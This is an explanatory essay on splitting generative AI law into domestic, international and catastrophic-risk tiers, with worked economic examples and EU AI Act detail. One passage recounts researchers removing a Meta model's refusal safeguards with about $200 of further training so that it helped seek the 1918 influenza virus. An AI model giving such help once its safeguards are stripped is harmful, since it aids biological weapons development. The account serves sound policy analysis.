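# Dividing the regulation of generative AI between national law, international agreement and rules for catastrophic risk

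## Generative AI and the three tiers of rules

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, audio, video, code or actions in response to instructions. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators such as Midjourney and coding agents such as Claude Code. Most of these products run on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and support many different products. Its harms vary greatly in reach. A scam may ruin one family, a false video may spread across several countries in an afternoon, and a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could contribute to deaths anywhere. One way to organise the law on these harms is to divide it into three tiers of rules, one domestic, one international and one for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harm that is hard to reverse.

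### From chips to users

Developers train a general-purpose model by running an enormous body of text, pictures or sound through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A language model learns largely by guessing missing words, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the connections. This first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model, often with human feedback, and combine it with a chat window, content filters and web access. The finished product is called a system, and a law can attach duties to the system or to the model inside it. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system built on models such as GPT-5.

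Many organisations share this work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found relationships among about 9,700 of them by searching news reports, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. Such a search misses private deals, and because it began from 36 model providers, the map is densest around those firms. The map shows a network with loops more than a straight line. For example, user data flows back to improve models. But a simplified chain is enough to show whom a government could regulate.

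| Step | Who works there | What a rule could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | ASML (manufacturing machines), TSMC (manufacture), NVIDIA and AMD (design) | Export licences, records of buyers |
| Data centre | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Checks on customers, reports of very large training runs |
| Trained model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral | Tests before release, safeguards, protection against theft |
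| Application | Firms that adapt a model or build it into a product | Labels on generated content, compliance with medical, credit or employment law |
| User | Businesses, public bodies, individuals | Care in professional use, liability for fraud or harassment |

The number of firms a regulator would have to watch changes sharply along the AI supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that step scores 10,000. AI chip packaging, about 90% of which is done by TSMC, scores 8,100. Cloud computing scores 1,410, and the use of frontier models,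 those at or near the highest capability reached so far, scores about 1,150. The frontier model figure comes only from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so the true concentration may well be higher, though it is unlikely to be as high as in chipmaking.

Chips therefore look like a convenient point to regulate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants necessary for making AI chips at fewer than 20. But an official who inspects a chip shipment cannot tell whether the buyer will train a chatbot or a climate model, and most governments have no such plant on their territory. Akimitsu concludes that competition law cannot reach the upstream firms and that governments must rely on export controls and industrial policy instead. At the other end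 of the chain, a local authority can see exactly what a user did, but there are almost a billion users, according to a February 2026 estimate by Bengio and colleagues.

### Why rules for single-purpose AI fit badly

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, regulators who dealt with AI mostly had predictive systems in mind. A predictive system does one job, such as estimating whether a loan applicant will repay, and developers train it on past cases with known outcomes. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, examine which assumptions from that period no longer hold.

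The most obvious change is that a generative model has no fixed task. One model can screen job applicants, write stories for children, draft contracts and produce software. These uses risk, respectively, discrimination, unsuitable content, breaches of confidentiality and security holes. Hiring, credit and tenant-screening tools were similar enough that one set of demands about fairness and explanation could cover them all. The uses of a generative model share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size or its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Wang and Barocas argue that rules based on those properties are broad in scope but shallow in substance.

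The European Union ran into this difficulty while drafting the AI Act, its main law on AI. According to *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024), the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI into tiers of risk. Models that only enable later applications did not fit these tiers, so legislators had to add a clause for them midway through the negotiations.

Generative models are also harder to test. An evaluator can test a credit system on past cases held back for the purpose and count how often it is right, and a colleague with the same data should get the same result. Generative models have no comparable set of correct answers, so evaluators give them general tests of reasoning, language or bias. The scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave in a law office after someone has rewritten its instructions or trained it further. Wang and Barocas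 therefore doubt laws that depend on tests before release, such as California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or enable "critical harm". The objection seems weaker for the gravest dangers than for everyday ones, because an evaluator can ask a model directly for help with a pathogen, and a useful answer is alarming whatever product later uses the model.

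Generative AI also makes it harder to decide who is liable for a harm. The developer of a predictive system often works alongside the customer, and both know its purpose. A generative model may pass from its provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, to a firm that adapts it, to another that builds it into an application, and then to a deployer, which uses it in its own work. Courts generally limit liability to harms that a defendant could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose is legally treated as a provider. This rule settles some cases, but in others nobody can separate the original model's contribution from the adapter's. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may never learn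 that someone has adapted it.

Legal scholars disagree about the remedy. Wang and Barocas would regulate uses and their effects. They would regulate the technical properties of models only when use-based rules are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to regulate AI as a technology, with official review before developers train and release a system, because courts are slow and victims often cannot trace a harm to a wrongdoer. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because the exception that Wang and Barocas allow covers many of the dangers that most trouble Arbel and colleagues. This overlap is a good reason to have separate rules for catastrophic risk.

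### Levels of authority, binding law and soft law

In multi-level governance, several levels of public authority, from town councils to international bodies, share power over a subject, usually with companies and other private organisations taking part. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks developed the idea in the early 1990s, when power in Europe was moving from national capitals up to the European institutions and down to the regions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises the two forms they distinguish. General-purpose jurisdictions, such as a city, a state or a country, exist at a limited number of levels and handle most public business within their borders. Task-specific jurisdictions handle a single problem, such as a shared river or fishery, and may overlap.

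The AI Act operates at several levels. *MARLA* (2026), a study of how regulators learn under the Act, describes a system in which the European level sets uniform requirements and companies pass incident reports and practical experience up through national authorities. The levels adapt at different speeds. A company may change its practice within days or weeks, national guidance may take months, and amending the Act or its technical standards takes years.

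Each level can use binding law or soft law. Binding law, also called hard law, includes statutes, which bind the people and firms they cover, and treaties, which bind the states that join them. Treaties typically do not bind companies directly, so states have to pass their own legislation. Soft law consists of codes, standards and declarations that guide conduct without legal force. Arbel and colleagues describe it as fast and easy to use across borders. However, the actors whose compliance matters most can ignore it. Soft law can gain force indirectly. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's 1964 principles for research on human subjects, binds nobody by itself, but domestic laws have incorporated its principles and journals require researchers to comply with them.

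Domestic and international rules can each be either binding or voluntary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that South Korea has a general AI statute with lower-ranking instruments under it, while the United Kingdom and Australia have no such statute and rely on many lower-ranking instruments. It also finds that France and Germany take their binding rules from the European Union and add only soft law of their own.

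### Three harms, three tiers

Voice-cloning fraud belongs mainly to the domestic tier. For example, a fraudster might copy a young man's voice from a recording, telephone his mother and beg for money. If the mother, her bank and the telephone company are all in one country, that country's police and consumer regulator can act, and its law already forbids the fraud. Legislators can add duties for the company that sells the cloning tool. Arbel and colleagues single out widely available voice-cloning services as a suitable target for regulation or prohibition.

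The problem of incompatible labels belongs to the international tier. Suppose one country requires an invisible watermark in AI-generated video, while its neighbour requires a written record attached to the file, and platforms in the neighbouring country read only the record. A film-maker can then obey the law at home and still send a video across the border that appears unlabelled. Each law may be sensible on its own, but the two don't work together, so the countries need a common standard or an agreement to recognise each other's labels. Many groups are working on this kind of compatibility, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate them.

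AI help with biological weapons belongs to the catastrophic-risk tier. Arbel and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a Meta model for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus, and it refused. The researchers then spent roughly $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, after which it complied. The experiment is old and concerned one open-weight model, and Arbel and colleagues grant that instructions are not the hardest part of building such a weapon. It is better evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply than that an attack was feasible. Concern has grown since then, and Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

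The three tiers overlap because they classify rules in two ways. "Domestic" and "international" refer to who makes a rule, while "catastrophic" refers to how severe the harm would be, and each law or study sets its own threshold for that. Any level of authority may regulate catastrophic harm. California's legislature tried to with SB 1047, the European Union does so in the AI Act's provisions on "systemic risk", a national government can restrict chip exports, and countries can conclude a treaty. A rule about biological weapons may therefore belong to both the catastrophic-risk tier and the domestic tier.

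Everyday harms also cross the tiers. The fraudster may be calling from abroad with a model from a third country, so the police need foreign help even though the crime remains an offence under domestic law. If someone used the same cloning tool to imitate a president during a military crisis, the possible harm would be far greater. Which level should act depends on severity and on other matters, such as where the harm falls and who can prevent it. In Hooghe and Marks's terms, the domestic tier rests on general-purpose jurisdictions, whereas the catastrophic-risk tier looks more like a task-specific jurisdiction that cuts across them. A company may therefore owe duties under all three tiers for a single model, and several authorities may claim authority over the same grave danger, or each may wait for another to deal with it.

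### Proposals of 2023 and 2024

The idea of dividing AI rules into parts took shape soon after ChatGPT's release, though the early authors cut the subject in different places. In August 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, called for at least three overlapping regimes. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, sorted them by function:

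- A scientific body, on the model of the UN's climate panel, would establish facts and advise governments.
- Arrangements centred on the United States and China would prevent an arms race, with checks on chips and data centres borrowed from arms control.
- A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the body that watches over global finance, would respond to crises and could order the removal of an extremely dangerous open model.

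All three regimes are global. Bremmer and Suleyman reasoned that one badly governed country or company could undo everyone else's precautions, so the rules must have no gaps. They also conceded that governments can do little to stop a model from spreading once someone has trained it, which makes a system without gaps hard to imagine. In their plan, national regulators mainly support the global bodies.

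The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American policy organisation concerned with technology and national security. Its 2023 memo, *Governance of Generative AI*, advised the United States to let existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors, to concentrate on the most consequential uses, and to consider a central AI authority later for problems that fall between sectors. For problems that cross borders, it proposed a forum under the G20, the group of major economies, with separate strands for criminal and terrorist use, serious damage to society, and interference by one state in another. SCSP thought a formal treaty unlikely, so the forum would work through soft law, with national regulators putting it into effect and reviewing one another's implementation. Unusually, a country would gain a seat if it was home to a developer whose model exceeded a set amount of training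 compute, and the developer would gain a vote too.

Arbel and colleagues give the clearest account of how domestic and international regulation should relate. They write that domestic regulation should be "strategically compatible with, but independent of, international regulation". A familiar objection is that a country which regulates alone will fall behind its rivals. They reply that the United States, as a leader in the field, has room to act by itself, that doing so would show other governments it was serious, and that successful international measures have often grown out of domestic ones. They also see a place for individual American states, whose experiments others can copy or avoid. Their reply is persuasive for harms that a country can contain on its own, but less so where a rival's unregulated model could cause the same catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues themselves hold that effective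 regulation will ultimately require international cooperation.

None of these proposals separates domestic, international and catastrophic-risk rules into three tiers. Bremmer and Suleyman say little about domestic rules, SCSP places terrorism and social harm in the same forum, and Arbel and colleagues let the fear of catastrophe shape their advice for both the domestic and international levels.

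## How to decide which level should govern a risk

Voice-cloning fraud, incompatible labels and AI help with biological weapons are fairly easy to assign to a level. Most risks are harder to place, and governments disagree about them. The usual starting point is subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. Economists have a more exact version, which compares a country's gains from a rule with everyone else's.

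### Why the lowest level comes first

The best-known legal statement of subsidiarity is Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. Outside its exclusive areas of authority, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. The higher level therefore bears the burden of proof. Similar arguments appear in disputes between American states and the federal government. But the treaty sets no standard for "sufficiently", so politicians can usually interpret it to favor whichever level they want to hold power.

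In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates set out his decentralization theorem for public services that cost no more to provide locally than centrally and have no effects across borders. It holds that people are at least as well off if each place chooses its own level of such a service as they would be under any uniform level.

Let Vᵢ(x) be country i's net benefit from a rule of strictness x. If countries choose separately, each picks the x that maximizes its Vᵢ. A uniform rule sets the same x for every country, so it cannot give any of them more than separate choice does. It gives them all as much only if the same x is best for each.

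Suppose two countries disagree about how often a chatbot must remind users that it is a machine. On a ten-point scale of strictness, one wants a 2 and the other wants an 8, and each country's loss is the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets. Any common rule between 2 and 8 gives them a total loss of 6, while separate rules give them no loss because each country gets the rule it wants.

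Generative AI often fails to meet the theorem's conditions. Testing a frontier model is expensive, so thirty countries waste money if each repeats a test they could share. The effects of generative AI also cross borders. Oates further assumed that a central authority must impose the same level of regulation on everybody, but a real agreement can set a minimum and let countries go beyond it. Central action therefore has somewhat smaller drawbacks than the theorem implies.

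### When a country's own interest is too small

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the country or company that makes the decision. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the growth of global AI initiatives partly to cross-border externalities and partly to AI development that spans several countries.

The effect on a government's choice is easy to write down. Let c be the cost of a safeguard to the country that adopts it, and let bᵢ be the benefit to country i. A country that considers only its own interest adopts the safeguard if its own benefit exceeds the cost:

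bᵢ > c

The safeguard is worthwhile overall if the benefits to all n countries together exceed the cost:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c

A country may not adopt a safeguard that costs more than it saves that country, even if the total benefit to all countries exceeds the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents harm worth 6 at home and 3 in each of four other countries. The country that pays would lose 4, so it does nothing, although the total benefit is 18. If all five countries are in the same position, none of them acts.

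Suppose the five then sign an agreement under which each adopts the safeguard. Each pays 10 and receives 6 from its own safeguard and 12 from the others', a net gain of 8. However, a country that quietly drops out saves 10 and loses only 6, so it ends up with 12 instead of 8. The agreement therefore needs some way to detect and discourage cheating. If a single country is reluctant, paying it might also work. Its four neighbours together gain 12 from its safeguard, and it needs only a little more than 4 from them to make adopting the safeguard worthwhile.

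A fraud rule can look quite different. Imagine that a government requires banks to delay large transfers when a cloned voice may have deceived the customer. The rule costs 4, saves 9 at home and saves 1 abroad, because a few foreign customers use the same banks. There is a spillover, but it changes nothing, since the government has good reason to act anyway. An externality justifies action at a higher level only if it is large enough to alter what the lower level would do. (Where a government chooses how strict to be, and not simply whether to act, even a modest spillover can leave the rule somewhat too lax.)

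Spillovers can also be harmful. A country may gain from an export restriction that hurts its foreign customers more than it helps anyone. The table compares this case with the other two, again using invented figures.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit at home | Effect on other countries | Total benefit | Would the country act alone? | Worthwhile overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguard | 10 | 6 | +12 | 18 | No | Yes |
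| Bank fraud rule | 4 | 9 | +1 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Export restriction | 10 | 14 | −9 | 5 | Yes | No |

For the export restriction, a higher level would serve to restrain a government. Most writing on international AI governance focuses on countries that do too little, but the same reasoning applies to countries that do too much at others' expense.

### Risks that depend on the least careful developer

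For some dangers, everyone's safety depends on whoever takes the least care. Economists call protection against such dangers a weakest-link good. Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced the idea in 1983, pictured a low-lying island where each landowner maintains one stretch of the sea wall, so the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected.

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given period, and their failures are independent. The chance that none of them does so is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.904, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. If four developers cut their risk to 0.2% and the fifth does not, the overall chance is

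1 − (0.998⁴ × 0.98) ≈ 2.8%

If the fifth had joined them, the figure would be about 1%. The one careless developer now accounts for most of the remaining danger, so further effort by the four careful ones can reduce it very little.

This case is less severe than Hirshleifer's sea wall, because the four reduced the total substantially. Accidents add up in this way. Deliberate misuse is closer to the sea wall, because an attacker can look for the least protected model. If a terrorist has a 2% chance of success with a poorly guarded model and a 0.2% chance with a well guarded one, and can choose freely, the risk stays at 2% until the last developer improves. An open-weight model without effective safeguards makes such a choice easy. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe a computer search that found 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX. A single group was enough to produce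 this list, although a list of molecules is a long way from a weapon.

The incentives also differ. In the safeguard example, a country does best if the others provide the safeguard and it contributes nothing. On the island, a landowner whose neighbours have all raised their walls has a strong reason to raise the last one, because that wall alone now determines whether the island floods. Mistrust and lack of means are greater obstacles there than temptation, so giving the weakest member money or expertise may achieve more than a penalty. Frontier AI probably has some of both problems, since a developer that skips precautions may also gain time on its competitors.

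### Four reasons to cooperate

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) turned such concerns into a framework for setting priorities. They accept that cooperation is complex and costly and that many AI issues do not need it. They look at four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. Bengio and colleagues use the same four in their 2026 report, but Stephen Clare helped write both, so the report is not independent support for the framework.

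Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a place with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones. According to United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage*, countries regulate AI differently because their political systems, economic priorities and social values differ, which leaves companies facing uneven rules. Arbitrage can lead a government to drop a law that would otherwise be worthwhile. If a law costs 4 and yields 9 at home, but drives away business worth another 6, a government that counts only domestic costs and benefits will drop it. The harm the law was meant to prevent may also continue if the company keeps serving the same customers from abroad.

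In *AI regulation*, Lancieri describes this contest as a game in three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct that harms its citizens. Companies then either adapt their products or try to escape the rule. Finally, the government either tolerates some escape or extends its rule across borders. Lancieri calls this model naive because nobody in it can influence another country's law, though real governments and companies try to. But it shows that a country with a large market can respond to arbitrage without a treaty, by imposing conditions on everyone who sells there, as the European Union does. A small country that tries this may lose access to the product.

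Governance capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise and legal reach that a government needs to enforce a rule, is very unevenly spread. Bengio and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and about a quarter from China, so most governments have no major developer within their borders. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, find a similar divide in the data centres that run AI. States that host this equipment are better placed to impose rules through it. A country with weak capacity may also lose access to the technology. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that developers may be unwilling to export powerful systems to places with inconsistent or unsuitable rules.

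Interoperability means that rules and technical systems from different countries can work together. In an example from *Position* (2026), a system counts as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its provider must repeat assessments and may give up on a market. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) says that diverging rules also create uncertainty about liability and pressure to store data locally. Tech Policy Press' *The need for and pathways to AI regulatory and technical interoperability* cites a 2023 finding by APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, that compatible frameworks could raise cross-border AI services by 11 to 44% a year. That range is very wide, and the estimate covers trade rather than safety.

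Complaints about fragmentation also mix rules that differ only in strictness with rules that conflict. Where one rule is merely stricter than another, a company can usually obey the stricter one everywhere, at some expense. Tech Policy Press describes a healthcare algorithm that follows strict European data rules and might violate American state laws permitting wider collection of biometric data, but a company does not break a permissive law by collecting less than it allows. Complying with both rules is impossible only when they require incompatible things, such as two rival formats for the same label. The case for international action is much stronger for these conflicts.

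### Nine policy areas

Dennis and colleagues applied their four factors to nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models. They found strong benefits from internationalising five of them and lower or mixed benefits from internationalising the other four.

| Policy area | What the rules would deal with | Benefit of internationalising |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Cloud companies' checks on customers and very large training runs | Strong |
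| Content provenance | Marks or records that show where a text, image or video came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of a model's abilities and weaknesses | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Reports of failures and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Developers' procedures for finding and reducing dangers | Strong |
| Data privacy | Collection and use of personal data | Lower or mixed |
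| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who may obtain advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Unfair treatment of groups by an AI system | Lower or mixed |

The four factors probably explain most of these results. Content provenance is almost entirely an interoperability problem, as when the film-maker's labelled video appears unlabelled abroad. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that existing standards organisations make authentication technologies compatible and that countries build a shared network for tracing AI-generated content. A label also helps viewers abroad, while the company that attaches it bears the cost.

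Monitoring incidents in one country can greatly benefit others. A hospital may discover a fault in a model that hospitals in fifty other countries also use. The country that investigates pays for the work and the others get the warning free, so each country is likely to investigate too little. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a working exchange of incident reports would need, including common incident categories, reliable identification of models and coordinated updates. Its practical test is whether investigators can follow an incident across borders without losing track of who was responsible or needlessly exposing sensitive information. An agreement to share reports would fail that test if one country logged a fault under the model's name and another country logged the same fault under the app's name.

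Governments have two reasons to cooperate on evaluations and risk management protocols. Few can test a frontier model well, and separate tests of the same model duplicate work. *Position* argues for a common technical layer that would describe AI risks in a form computers can read and would leave national laws in place. This fits subsidiarity fairly well, because two countries can share a measurement and still disagree about how much risk to accept. But *Position* also warns that standards can shut out small firms and companies from poorer countries unless the standards are open and cheap to use. Closed or expensive standards could therefore widen the gap in capacity that cooperation was meant to narrow.

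National oversight of compute providers is unusually easy to avoid, because a developer that dislikes one country's checks can rent computing power in another without moving its staff. The largest cloud companies also operate in many countries, so a government that wants to know about a training run may have to ask a foreign company about a foreign data centre.

Bias mitigation, by contrast, comes close to meeting the conditions of Oates's theorem, because most of the harm falls on people in the country where an employer or bank uses the system, and countries differ about which groups need protection and what counts as fair. A test for caste discrimination, for example, is much more useful in India than in Norway. Data provenance (which concerns what goes into a model, whereas content provenance concerns what comes out) raises questions of copyright and consent on which national laws differ.

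Data privacy is harder to classify. Countries' values differ, which favours national rules, but personal data constantly cross borders. *AI Governance Day*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists data privacy and cross-border data flows among the matters that might need international regulation. The two levels can govern different parts of the problem, since countries can keep their own rules on what a company may do with a medical record and still need an agreement on what happens when the record goes abroad.

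The ratings call for some caution because all four factors are reasons to cooperate, and none measures the drawbacks of cooperation. A strong rating therefore shows that there is much to gain, but not that an agreement is worth having on any terms. Nor does a "mixed" rating show that control should be national. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the institutes behind the study, goes further in its own summary of *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, concluding that the four lower-rated areas should stay national or be less internationalised. That conclusion follows for bias but is much less obvious for chips.

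### The odd case of chips

At first sight, chip distribution should be among the strongest candidates for international rules. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarises the case for regulating large-scale computing power, which is that its supply is concentrated and officials can detect it, count it and deny it to particular users. The externalities are also very large, since a chip sold in one country may be used to train a model that affects every other country.

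Yet the same features reduce the need for a worldwide agreement. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and NVIDIA is American, so a handful of governments can restrict supply without the consent of the rest. A country without such a company can contribute little beyond a promise not to resell chips. Arbitrage is also harder, because a maker of advanced chips has no alternative to ASML, whereas a developer can switch cloud providers in an afternoon. This may be why Dennis and colleagues rated oversight of cloud companies so much higher than control of the chips inside their data centres.

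Restricting chips also involves a conflict of interest that the other areas mostly lack. Countries can share an incident report at no loss to anyone, but a chip that goes to one buyer is not available to another, and states often withhold chips to stay ahead. In the symbols used earlier, bᵢ is positive for the countries that impose the restriction and negative for those it targets. Whether the sum is positive depends on how much the restriction reduces shared dangers and how much it merely moves an advantage from one country to another, and governments are unlikely to agree on that.

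A global arrangement would also be hard to police. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several proposals for international control and finds that they all rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

These are good arguments against a worldwide regime, but they don't show that each supplier should act alone. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes recent American policy on chip exports as inconsistent. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to restrict access to American chips around the world, and the Trump administration dropped it within months. Such changes impose an externality on America's partners by disrupting industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, which Chatham House says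 need a stable position to follow.

The lower rating for chips therefore seems right for an agreement among all states but too low for one among the main suppliers. "International" can mean anywhere from two governments to nearly two hundred, so a single rating can hide what size of group would work.

### When cooperation costs more than it yields

Bengio and colleagues list several drawbacks of international coordination. It limits national sovereignty, so a parliament may no longer be able to change a rule its voters dislike. It also leaves less room for experiments, which matter because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best. Negotiations among countries with different priorities can take a long time, and a common framework may fit a country's culture, economy or institutions badly.

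Cihon and Kemp, in *Fragmentation and the Future*, reached similar conclusions from the history of environmental, trade and security agreements. A central body can be more efficient and carry more political weight, and it may stop states from choosing whichever forum suits them best, but it may also be slow and brittle. They also found that deep rules are hard to combine with adequate participation. Demanding agreements put countries off, so the ones that every country will sign tend to require little.

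We can subtract these costs from the benefits. In the safeguard example, the agreement was worth 8 to each of the five countries. If a badly fitting rule costs each country 5 and administration costs each another 4, the agreement leaves all of them worse off than having no safeguard. Delay can also reduce an agreement's value. If the figures are annual and the safeguard will be obsolete in five years, an immediate agreement is worth 40 to each country. If talks take four years, it is worth 8, and the harm from those four years has already happened.

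National rules are therefore the better choice where spillovers are small, where countries want different things, or where a government would act without an agreement. They are also better while regulators are still learning, since a premature international standard would spread the same mistake everywhere. Countries with their own rules can still cooperate. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* predicts that AI governance will develop through overlapping networks, as it has in finance and food safety. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) likewise prefer to strengthen and connect existing weak institutions. Countries can then cooperate as much as each risk requires. Sharing a list of incident categories means giving up almost no sovereignty, and recognizing another country's tests means giving up a little more. A treaty with inspections means giving up far more, so its benefit must be correspondingly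 large.

International agreement on the gravest dangers would bring that benefit, but it is especially hard to reach. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, while China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that meaningful agreement in advance is nearly impossible, so effort should go mainly into improving how countries react once transformative AI arrives. That advice is least convincing for harms that are hard to reverse, because even a good reaction may come too late.

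Partial action may still help a great deal if a general agreement is out of reach. In the calculation with five developers, precautions by four of them achieved four-fifths of the reduction possible with all five. A few governments with jurisdiction over most of the leading developers could therefore greatly reduce the risk of accidents without waiting for the rest. They could do far less about an attacker who can choose the one model without precautions.

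## National rules for everyday uses and harms

A single government can regulate most everyday harms from generative AI, and fraud, privacy and consumer law already cover much of the conduct. The hard part is deciding what each company in the supply chain should do.

### Seven everyday harms

| Harm | Instrument that fits | Party it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people or events) | Criminal law, labelling duties, payment rules | The fraudster; providers and deployers; banks |
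| Loss of privacy | Data protection law | Whoever decides why and how to use personal data |
| Copyright infringement | Copyright law and its exceptions | The provider that copies works for training; anyone who publishes an infringing output |
| Discrimination | Equality law, checks on screening systems | The employer or lender; the system's provider |
| Unsafe advice | Consumer law, professional licensing | The company that offers the advice; the professional who relies on it |
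| Harm to children | Bans on sexual abuse material, design duties for chatbots | Providers, platforms and users |
| Damage that leaves a victim out of pocket | Negligence and product liability law | Whichever firm a court holds responsible |

One duty is seldom enough to prevent discrimination. Equality law forbids an employer to reject applicants for their sex, whether a manager or a model sorts them. The employer knows the job and the applicants but cannot see inside the model, and checking for bias may require data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which privacy law protects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, eased this conflict between bias checks and privacy law. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data to find and correct bias, and the regulation extends that permission to deployers and to providers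 of other systems. Among other conditions, they may use the sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must delete it afterwards.

Copyright law has to apply to developers, because the copying takes place when they train a model, before anyone uses it. European law lets developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, while American courts decide case by case whether the copying is fair use. The same training may therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

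Unsafe advice fits poorly into existing liability law. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. The court reasoned that product liability covers things, not the ideas in a book. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a user's photograph lies somewhere between a book and a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, but courts still have to decide when a wrong answer is a defect.

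### The European Union's risk classes

The AI Act sorts systems into four classes, mainly by what people use them for:

- Prohibited practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High-risk systems, which include AI for hiring or credit decisions and AI safety components in products such as lifts.
- Systems that could deceive people, such as chatbots and image generators, which carry transparency duties.
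- Everything else, for which the Act has few specific requirements.

A system can fall into two classes at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants may be high-risk and also have to tell them that it is a machine. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and providers of the most capable models have more.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and data, document it, provide for human oversight and monitor it after sale (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, so companies would have faced duties without knowing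 how to meet them.

The postponement may last longer than those dates suggest. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling identical copies. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, though one meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The length of the exemption depends largely on which software updates count as significant. Equality law still applies to the employer in the meantime, so applicants can complain even though the tool has not had to undergo the preventive checks.

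### Marks, labels and a new ban

The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must design chatbots and AI agents so that people know they are dealing with a machine. They must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must tell people who are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

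Unlike a visible label, a mark, such as a watermark or a record attached to the file, is meant to be read by software. The provider must mark the content and also make a detection tool available to people who come across it. The mark should withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks, and different providers' tools should work together. The law requires all this only as far as it is technically feasible. Source code and the output of standard editing tools do not need a mark.

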